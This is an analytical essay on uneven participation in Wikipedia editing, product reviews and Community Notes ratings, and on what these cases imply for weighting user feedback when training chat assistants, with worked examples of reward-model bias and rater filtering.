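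Suppose three people write an article that gets 1,000 views a month. Ana writes 300 words in one edit at the start of the year. Ben makes 16 small corrections at the start of March, which add 50 words. Chloe adds 450 words in three edits at the start of November. At the end of the year, all 800 words are still there.

| | Edits | Surviving words | Word views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 (5%) | 300 (38%) | 3.6 million (72%) |
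| Ben | 16 (80%) | 50 (6%) | 0.5 million (10%) |
| Chloe | 3 (15%) | 450 (56%) | 0.9 million (18%) |

Ben ranks first by edits, Chloe by surviving words and Ana by views. All three rankings are correct, but only the ranking by views reflects how much of each person's writing readers have seen.

On Wikipedia, the top 10% of editors by number of edits accounted for 86% of word views, and the top 0.1% accounted for 44%. Individual rankings by edits and by word views differed a great deal. Bots, programs that edit automatically, took at least 20 of the top 50 places by edits but only two by word views. Of the ten people with the most word views, only three were among the top 50 by edits.

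The 86% figure is consistent with Swartz's claim. The study covered 4.2 million editors, so the top tenth contained about 420,000 people, many of whom can't have made more than a few dozen edits. Some of Swartz's outsiders would have been in the top tenth.

The 44% is harder to reconcile with Swartz's claim that outsiders provide nearly all of the content. Part of the difference may come from sampling, since he picked articles at random while word views give popular articles more weight. Priedhorsky and colleagues' method also favours insiders, because it credits a paragraph moved from one article to another to the editor who moved it.

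Anonymous editors may matter even more. They accounted for about a quarter of all word views (9 trillion of 34 trillion). If the 44% figure excludes them, the top 0.1% accounted for about 32% of all word views. Some anonymous editors may also have been regulars who hadn't logged in, which would make Swartz's outsiders look more numerous than they were.

Kittur and colleagues offer further evidence against Swartz. People with fewer than 100 edits added 0.86 words for every word they removed, while people with more than 10,000 added 1.81. But a vandal who deletes a 2,000-word article offsets much of what other newcomers write, so the ratio probably understates what well-meaning newcomers add. Chhabra and Iyengar (2020), in *Who Writes Wikipedia?*, still considered the contribution of less active users poorly understood.

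### Choosing what to count in chat data

Which group dominates an assistant's data can depend on the unit of measurement in the same way. Suppose a developer has one month of data from three people. One asks quick questions, one pastes in long files of code, and one writes fiction and often regenerates it.

| | Conversations | Tokens | Feedback events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick questions | 60 (60%) | 60,000 (5%) | 5 (5%) |
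| Code | 15 (15%) | 900,000 (75%) | 15 (15%) |
| Fiction | 25 (25%) | 240,000 (20%) | 80 (80%) |

The relevant column depends on how the developer trains the model. If each feedback event becomes one preference pair, the fiction writer supplies 80% of the training examples for the reward model. If the developer trains a model to imitate whole conversations and averages the loss over tokens, the programmer's conversations dominate the training. If the developer samples conversations to decide which subjects to improve, those of the person with quick questions dominate the sample.

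Nobody has a measure for chat that works like word views. A word on Wikipedia has an identifiable author, but training blends millions of events into the same parameters, so a developer can't tell whose feedback produced a given sentence of an answer. Estimating a group's influence would mean retraining the model without that group's data, or with that data weighted differently, and comparing the answers.

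### Whether prolific editors start out different

In *Wikipedians Are Born, Not Made* (2009), Panciera, Halfaker and Terveen found that people who became prolific editors did significantly more work on their first day than other newcomers did. This resembles the early and lasting differences among Bing Copilot's users.

The kind of work an editor does can still change. Swartz cites an analysis by Seth Anthony, who found that administrators had edited less often when they first joined but created much more substantive content, and later became what he called "janitors". In his sample, only about 10% of edits added real content, and administrators made none of those. An editor's record can therefore contain a few early articles and thousands of later corrections, and weighting it by number of edits mostly captures the corrections. A heavy user's chat history could be lopsided in the same way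 if the person settles into one repetitive task.

### How editors' interests shape coverage

In Wikipedia's first months, one enthusiast could noticeably affect what the encyclopedia covered. *Wikipedia 10K redux* (2010) reproduces an early list of contributors that credits Tim Shell with "the 13% of wikipedia devoted to" Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. The figure may be a joke, and it dates from when Wikipedia had very few articles. By April 2007 it had about 1.75 million, so even a few hundred pages on one novel would have been a tiny fraction.

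Broader evidence also shows that editors don't simply follow what readers want. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people viewed an article and how often anyone edited it. Gorbatâi (2012), in *Social Structure and Mechanisms of Collective Production*, points out that contributors to projects like Wikipedia have no equivalent of prices from which to learn what is in demand. But few edits don't necessarily mean poor coverage, since a popular article on a settled subject may need little work, while an obscure one may attract constant arguments over details.

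Having too many articles about one novel also does little harm to readers who want something else, because they can ignore those articles, and adding them doesn't shorten the article on diabetes. Users of a chat assistant can't ignore other people's feedback, because it can change the answers to their own questions.

### What other people can undo

A Wikipedia edit lasts only if other editors accept it, because anyone can compare it with the previous version, argue about it under shared rules and restore the old text. Priedhorsky and colleagues found 2.1 million incidents in which someone repaired damage, such as vandalism or an accidental deletion. Editors made 42% of these repairs within about one page view. Roughly 0.4% of page views showed a damaged article. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the method missed repairs without a clear comment and damage that nobody had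 repaired by the end of the study.

This protection depends on somebody noticing the damage. In early 2006, someone deleted all the text of the article "Message". It stayed blank for 35 hours, during which people viewed it about 120,000 times. It was a popular page that editors rarely visited, so perhaps nobody who saw the damage knew how to fix it.

Chat users can't check each other's feedback because their conversations are private. When someone regenerates an answer, no other user can see it or object. The developer can filter the data, but the people whose answers will change have no part in that decision.

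Wikipedia edits are also easier to reverse than feedback. One person can restore an article in a single edit after an enthusiast has padded it over 200 edits, but if a heavy user picks the longer of two answers 200 times, it takes 200 choices of the shorter one to bring the average back to even. A high share of edits therefore gives an editor less control than the same share of feedback events would give a chat user under activity weighting.

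Persistent editors still have advantages. *Who Killed Wikipedia* describes a largely closed community in which active editors often reverse newcomers' changes, and a thousand minor corrections can earn more standing than one excellent article. After Swartz published his essay, readers told him that insiders had deleted or rewritten their work. One could not vote in a Wikipedia election because he had contributed too little. These complaints show how a project open to anyone can still give regulars more power over its rules, but not how common such experiences were, because these readers chose to write in.

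Wikipedia editors and chat users also differ in motive. A prolific editor usually wants to improve an article for other readers and has to defend changes on those grounds. Someone who regenerates a story wants a better story for themselves and may have no opinion about what other people should get. When a few users account for a large share of regenerations, the data therefore mostly reflects what they wanted for themselves, whereas prolific editors' changes at least partly reflect their judgement of what readers need.

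Del.icio.us, a site for saving and labelling web links, was closer to chat in that people saved links mainly for their own use, and the site combined their choices into lists of popular pages. Kittur and colleagues found that its heaviest users, those with more than 628 bookmarks, supplied 78% of all bookmarks at their peak but only 27% by June 2006. As on Wikipedia, they kept adding more bookmarks, but the number of light users grew faster. An assistant's early feedback may likewise come from a smaller and more unusual group than its later feedback, so a developer who reuses old preference data could preserve the tastes of early enthusiasts long after they have become a minority of users.

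## Product reviews and Community Notes: who rates and how ratings are combined

A product review is more like a thumbs-up on an assistant's answer than a Wikipedia edit is, because it records an opinion rather than changing a text. Reviewing is also concentrated among a minority of users. About 20% of reviewers on Yelp, a site for rating local businesses, write 80% of its reviews, according to a figure that Choi and Maasberg (2021) quote. Because many people review the same restaurant or book, researchers can compare frequent and occasional reviewers directly, which is much harder to do with private chats.

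### Who buys and who bothers to review

Ratings on Amazon follow a J-shaped pattern, with many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between. *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* (Hu, Pavlou and Zhang, 2007) attributes this to two kinds of selection. People who expect to dislike a product rarely buy it, so they rarely review it. Buyers with very good or very bad experiences are also more likely to write a review than buyers who found the product ordinary.

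Suppose 1,000 people hear about an album. The buyers are 20% of those who would give it one or two stars, 30% of those who would give it three, 60% of those who would give it four and 90% of those who would give it five. Among the buyers, 40% of those who would give it one or five stars post a review, compared with 10% of those who would give it two or four and 5% of those who would give it three.

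| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Buyers | 5% | 10% | 31% | 31% | 23% | 3.6 |
| Reviewers | 12% | 6% | 9% | 18% | 55% | 4.0 |

In this example, only 10% of people would give the album five stars, but more than half of its reviews are five-star. Even if every buyer posted a review, the album's average rating would still be 0.6 stars higher than if everyone rated it.

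Hu and colleagues tested the idea by having everyone in a group review the same randomly chosen album. Only 3% gave it five stars, and 7% gave it one star. The ratings had a single peak, and their average was well below the album's average on Amazon. The experiment removed both kinds of selection at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Thumbs ratings of a chat assistant are probably filtered in the same two ways. People who dislike the assistant tend not to use it, and users rate only a few of its answers.

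### Early buyers with different tastes

The people who buy first may also differ from those who buy later. Li and Hitt (2007), in *Self Selection and Information Role of Online Product Reviews*, write the value of a product to person $i$ as

$$U_i=x_i+\tau q_i-p$$

where $x_i$ is the appeal of what the person can see before buying (such as a book's author), $q_i$ is the quality they discover afterwards, $\tau$ is the weight of that quality and $p$ is the price. People with a high $x_i$ buy first. If they also tend to have a high $q_i$, as an author's fans might, early reviews are too favourable. If they tend to have a low $q_i$, as with early buyers of business software who are quick to notice bugs, early reviews are too harsh. If $x_i$ and $q_i$ are unrelated, early reviews are representative even though the early buyers are unusual. Activity weighting works the same way, since it biases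 an average only when activity is correlated with preference.

Li and Hitt followed the running average of Amazon ratings for 2,203 hardback books. Across all of them, the average $T$ weeks after release was about

$$3.89+0.42\,e^{-0.156T}$$

A typical book therefore started at about 4.3 stars and lost half of its early advantage in four and a half weeks. Leaving out each book's first five reviews, which friends of the author might have written, made almost no difference. Ratings were more likely to fall for authors with more previous books, which fits the explanation that fans buy first.

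Individually, 70.8% of the books had falling averages, 18.2% had rising ones and the rest had no clear trend. These percentages are less reliable than the overall curve because successive running averages share most of their reviews, so a book can seem to have a trend even if its ratings arrive in random order. Even then, falls would be somewhat more common than rises, because most ratings are high and a book's first few reviews usually exceed its eventual average. These chance trends cancel out in the overall curve.

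For 427 books, the average rating fell below its long-run level before recovering. Li and Hitt argue that enthusiastic early reviews persuaded people to buy books that didn't suit them, and that these buyers' disappointed reviews then pulled the average down.

### Frequent reviewers are less extreme

Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, compiled over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. They measured how extreme ratings were by the share at either end of the scale (one or five stars on a five-star scale). Ratings were less extreme on platforms where each reviewer wrote more reviews, and this alone accounted for 39% of the differences between platforms.

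The comparison within Yelp is more convincing because the platforms differ in many other ways. For each restaurant, Schoenmueller and colleagues compared the most frequent quarter of reviewers with the least frequent quarter. One- and five-star ratings made up 36.1% of the frequent reviewers' ratings and 56.5% of the infrequent reviewers'. Both groups rated the same restaurants, so the gap can't be due to frequent reviewers choosing more ordinary places to eat.

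One explanation is that frequent reviewers are less selective. Someone who reviews every meal will review many ordinary ones, while someone who reviews one meal a year will probably pick a wonderful or terrible one. To test this, the researchers asked some students to review the last restaurant they had visited, and others to review one they had chosen to review or would be most likely to review. The first group most often gave four stars, while the second gave far more extreme ratings. Ratings of books showed the same pattern.

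Another explanation, given in *Reviewing Experts' Restraint from Extremes and Its Impact on Service Providers* (2020), is that experienced reviewers avoid extreme scores. If frequent raters are less selective about what they rate, their ratings give a developer a fuller picture of ordinary answers, but if they are only more restrained, a four from them may mean the same as a five from someone else.

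Frequent reviewers' ratings are less extreme, but not necessarily less favourable. At 63% of the Yelp restaurants where frequent and less frequent reviewers differed, frequent reviewers had the higher share of positive ratings, counting only ratings that were clearly positive or negative. However, platforms with more reviews per person had a lower share of positive ratings. Giving frequent reviewers more weight could therefore raise or lower an average, and only measurement can show which.

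For chat, the number of ratings someone gives is also a poor guide to how selective they are. A person who receives 3,000 answers a month and rates 30 gives six times as many ratings as someone who receives ten and rates five, but is much more selective, rating 1% of answers rather than 50%.

### Asking people who would not have volunteered

A company can try to offset the bias from people choosing when to leave a review by asking more customers to post one. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, studied a hotel group that surveyed guests privately and then invited a random selection of them to post a public review. The private survey recorded guests' opinions whether or not they posted a review.

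Without an invitation, very dissatisfied guests were the most likely to post, followed by very satisfied ones. Invitations made all guests more likely to post, especially those with moderate opinions, so the reviews became less extreme and more representative. But the average rating did not become more accurate, because invited and uninvited reviews overstated the average private score by the same amount.

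The reviews were too favourable even though the angriest guests were the most eager to write, possibly because hotels usually have many more delighted guests than furious ones. Over-representing both groups would then add more high ratings than low ones.

In other studies, asking more people did change the average, sometimes lowering it and sometimes raising it. Schoenmueller and colleagues had 146 people rate popular songs from a list, and the average ratings were significantly lower than Amazon's. The survey ratings also predicted sales better, although the comparison covered only 39 songs. The survey included people who might never have bought the songs, so it reduced both kinds of selection, while the hotel group could reach only its own guests. Karaman cites an earlier study in which invited reviews were more positive than uninvited ones.

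A chat developer could run the hotel group's test by asking randomly chosen users to rate randomly chosen answers, then comparing these ratings with the ones users volunteer. Splitting both sets by how much people use the assistant would show whether heavy or light users volunteer more representative ratings.

### How Community Notes combines ratings

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, handles uneven participation differently. Users write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful.

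Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million people. The Gini coefficient for ratings per person was 0.718. The most active 1% of raters gave 23.1% of all ratings, and the most active 10% gave 61.5%. The top 1%, about 10,700 people, averaged roughly 4,600 ratings each, compared with about 85 for the least active 90%. The researchers excluded anyone with fewer than ten ratings, so these figures understate the inequality in participation.

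X's published model predicts the rating that person $u$ will give note $n$, with "helpful" counted as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

The overall mean, $\mu$, is a baseline for all ratings. The rater intercept, $i_u$, is high for people who call most notes helpful, so their generosity doesn't count as evidence that a note is good. The viewpoint factors, $f_u$ and $f_n$, place the person and the note on a line. Their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, $i_n$, is the support that remains after accounting for viewpoint, and X mainly uses this number to decide whether to publish the note.

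The model starts with small random factors and adjusts every number to reduce the total squared error of its predictions. It has no labels for which side anyone is on, but people who rate notes alike end up close together. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the main line as political left versus right.

The fit also includes penalties for large values, which are 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Suppose raters belong to two camps, at $f_u=+1$ and $f_u=-1$, with $\mu=0.4$ and every $i_u=0$. Three notes receive 100 ratings each, all either "helpful" or "not helpful":

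| Note | Who rated it | Helpful votes | $i_n$ | $f_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 from the first camp, all favourable | 100% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 90 from the first camp, 90% favourable; 10 from the second, 10% favourable | 82% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| C | 50 from each camp, 70% favourable in both | 70% | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Note C has by far the highest intercept, although a simple vote count would put it last and note A first. For note A, the intercept and factor together have to raise the prediction from 0.4 to 1. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, an intercept of 0.1 and a factor of 0.5 give the smallest total penalty. Another 900 favourable ratings from the same camp would leave the intercept at 0.1. Viewpoint can't explain why both camps like note C, so the model has to give it a higher intercept.

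The full system has further rules, including a limit on how far $f_n$ can be from zero. Andreou and Sirivianos's estimates of $i_n$ still matched X's decisions closely in an earlier, smaller version of their analysis. In 99.3% of pairs of one published and one rejected note, the published note had the higher intercept.

### How prolific raters can still shape the result

A group of prolific raters can't publish a note just by agreeing with one another, but they can still influence what counts as disagreement in the model. This is because every rating has equal weight in the model's error, as it usually does in a reward model's loss.

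Suppose 100 heavy raters give 1,000 ratings each and disagree about whether official sources are trustworthy, while 5,000 light raters give ten ratings each and disagree about politics. The dispute over sources affects 100,000 ratings and the political dispute affects 50,000, so a model with only one line can reduce its error more by capturing the dispute over sources. Light raters from both parties would then sit near the middle of that line. If only one party's supporters rated a note, their approval could look like general support, and the note's intercept would rise.

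Andreou and Sirivianos likewise argue that a small core of heavy raters may shape the line, but did not test this. One test would be to give every rater the same total weight, refit the model and see which notes change status.

They did find that one line is too few. Adding a second reduced the typical error on unseen ratings from 0.309 to 0.290, while adding a third reduced it only to 0.289. They interpret the second line as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little political division, X published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement along the second line but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second line wouldn't by itself get more of these divisive notes published, because their intercepts are low in both versions of the model, but it would reveal that people at one end of that line support them.

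Heavy raters also have more clearly defined positions. Two political camps are visible among people with at least 50 ratings, but when everyone is included, most people appear to be near the middle. Andreou and Sirivianos attribute this to the penalty, which pulls people with few ratings towards zero. If everything else is held fixed, a rater's position is

$$f_u=\frac{\sum_n f_n e_{un}}{\sum_n f_n^2+0.03}$$

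where $e_{un}$ is the part of the rating that the mean and intercepts leave unexplained. Someone who has rated ten notes with factors of 0.05 gets a position only 45% as far from zero as it would be without the penalty. For ten notes with factors of 0.4, close to the average size, the figure is 98%. The penalty therefore has a large effect on people who rate only uncontroversial notes, but hardly any on people who rate divisive ones. Some occasional raters may really be more moderate, which would be the reverse of the pattern on Yelp, where frequent reviewers are the less extreme ones.

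The system also depends on enough people rating notes. Notes in Greek script receive a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X publishes 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% overall. After adjustment for the number of ratings, the Greek rate is 11.7%, so most of the gap comes from having too few raters, which a better formula for combining ratings can't fix.

### What would carry over to chat feedback

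The Community Notes model works because many people rate the same note and each person rates many notes. A chat answer usually has one reader. A thumbs-up from that reader may reflect the quality of the answer ($i_n$), the reader's generosity ($i_u$) or how well the answer suits their taste ($f_uf_n$), and one click isn't enough to separate these effects.

A developer could get around this by showing the same answers to many users, or by predicting the note's two numbers from the text. A reward model of this kind would score answer $y$ to conversation $x$ for user $u$ as

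$$r_u(x,y)=b(x,y)+f_u\,g(x,y)$$

where $b$ is the appeal that users share and $g$ describes a feature they disagree about, such as length. The developer would train the assistant on $b$ alone. Two users would no longer have to see the same answer, because what the model learns from one long answer would apply to others. But the developer would have to know which feedback came from the same person, and heavy users would supply most of the data for deciding what $g$ represents. If they disagree mainly about code style, the model may learn that dispute and miss a disagreement over length among light users.

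This search for agreement across camps, which designers call bridging, also differs from counting users equally. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the 20 heavy users pick the longer answer 70% of the time and the 980 light users pick it 40% of the time. If the model placed the two groups equally far from zero on opposite sides, they would have equal say, and the shared part of the score would reflect the midpoint, 55%. That is below the 64% from activity weighting but well above the 41% from user weighting. If the model placed zero closer to the larger group, the result would be closer to that group's preference. Bridging limits the influence heavy users gain from volume, but it can still give them far more influence than counting users equally would.

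Bridging also suits notes better than an assistant's answers. X has to show everyone the same note, so it makes sense to look for one that both camps accept. But an assistant can give one person a long answer and another a short one, and a medium-length answer acceptable to both might be neither's favourite. The case for bridging is stronger for things all users share, such as the default tone or how the assistant handles a political question.

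### Estimating who pays attention

Another approach is to estimate how careful each rater is. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer, and some people click at random to get on with their work. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to identify careless users even though no two people compare the same answers. The developer generates the two answers with different models, one known to be better on average. Careful users should choose the better model's answer more often than careless ones.

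If people who pay full attention choose the better model's answer with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

$$\frac12+\eta\left(\mu-\frac12\right)$$

Attentiveness runs from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who always judges carefully. An algorithm first estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, then uses each person's choices to estimate that person's attentiveness. The developer keeps only the choices of people who are probably attentive.

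Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who made 30 to 50 choices each. They trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family twice, once on all the choices and once on only those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Across four comparisons, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained one by 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users chose alike. The same scoring model judged the results and made the simulated users' careful choices. The test therefore shows that the method can recover one known standard from noisy data, but not how it would treat real people with different tastes.

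The test also can't show whether the method favours heavy users, because the simulated users all made similar numbers of choices. The formula suggests that the method can favour them. Suppose 80% of users are careful ($\eta=0.98$), 20% are careless ($\eta=0.2$) and $\mu$ is 0.74, one of the values in Cai and Li's tests. Suppose also that the developer keeps only users who are at least 95% likely to be careful given the evidence, which is a form of the rule Cai and Li suggest.

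| Recorded choices | Careful users kept | Careless users kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 21% | 2% |
| 20 | 56% | 5% |
| 50 | 77% | 2% |
| 200 | over 99% | under 1% |

Someone with five choices can't pass the filter, even by picking the better model's answer every time, while a careful person with 200 choices almost always passes. The filter therefore removes most light users and concentrates the dataset further among heavy users, although both groups are equally careful in this example.

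The developer could avoid this by removing only users who are at least 95% likely to be careless. That rule would keep nearly everyone with ten choices or fewer, including most of the careless ones. Ranking users and keeping the top 80%, as Cai and Li did in their experiments, would also remove fewer light users, because users about whom there is little evidence either way would tend to rank above clearly careless ones.

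Unusual taste can also look like carelessness. Someone who chooses the stronger model's answer 60% of the time might be judging carefully but find that model only slightly better for their questions ($\mu=0.6$, $\eta=1$). Or they might be judging carelessly on questions where that model is always better ($\mu=1$, $\eta=0.2$). Both cases give the same probability, so collecting more choices can't distinguish them. If the weaker model also writes shorter answers, a careful reader who likes short answers will look careless, and the filter will remove the feedback that would have shown the developer that some people want less text.

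Cai and Li suggest grouping users by the subjects they ask about and estimating a separate $\mu$ for each group. This helps when users want different things because they ask about different subjects, but two people who ask the same question can still want answers of different lengths. Grouping users by taste would require a record of their earlier choices, which light users often don't have.
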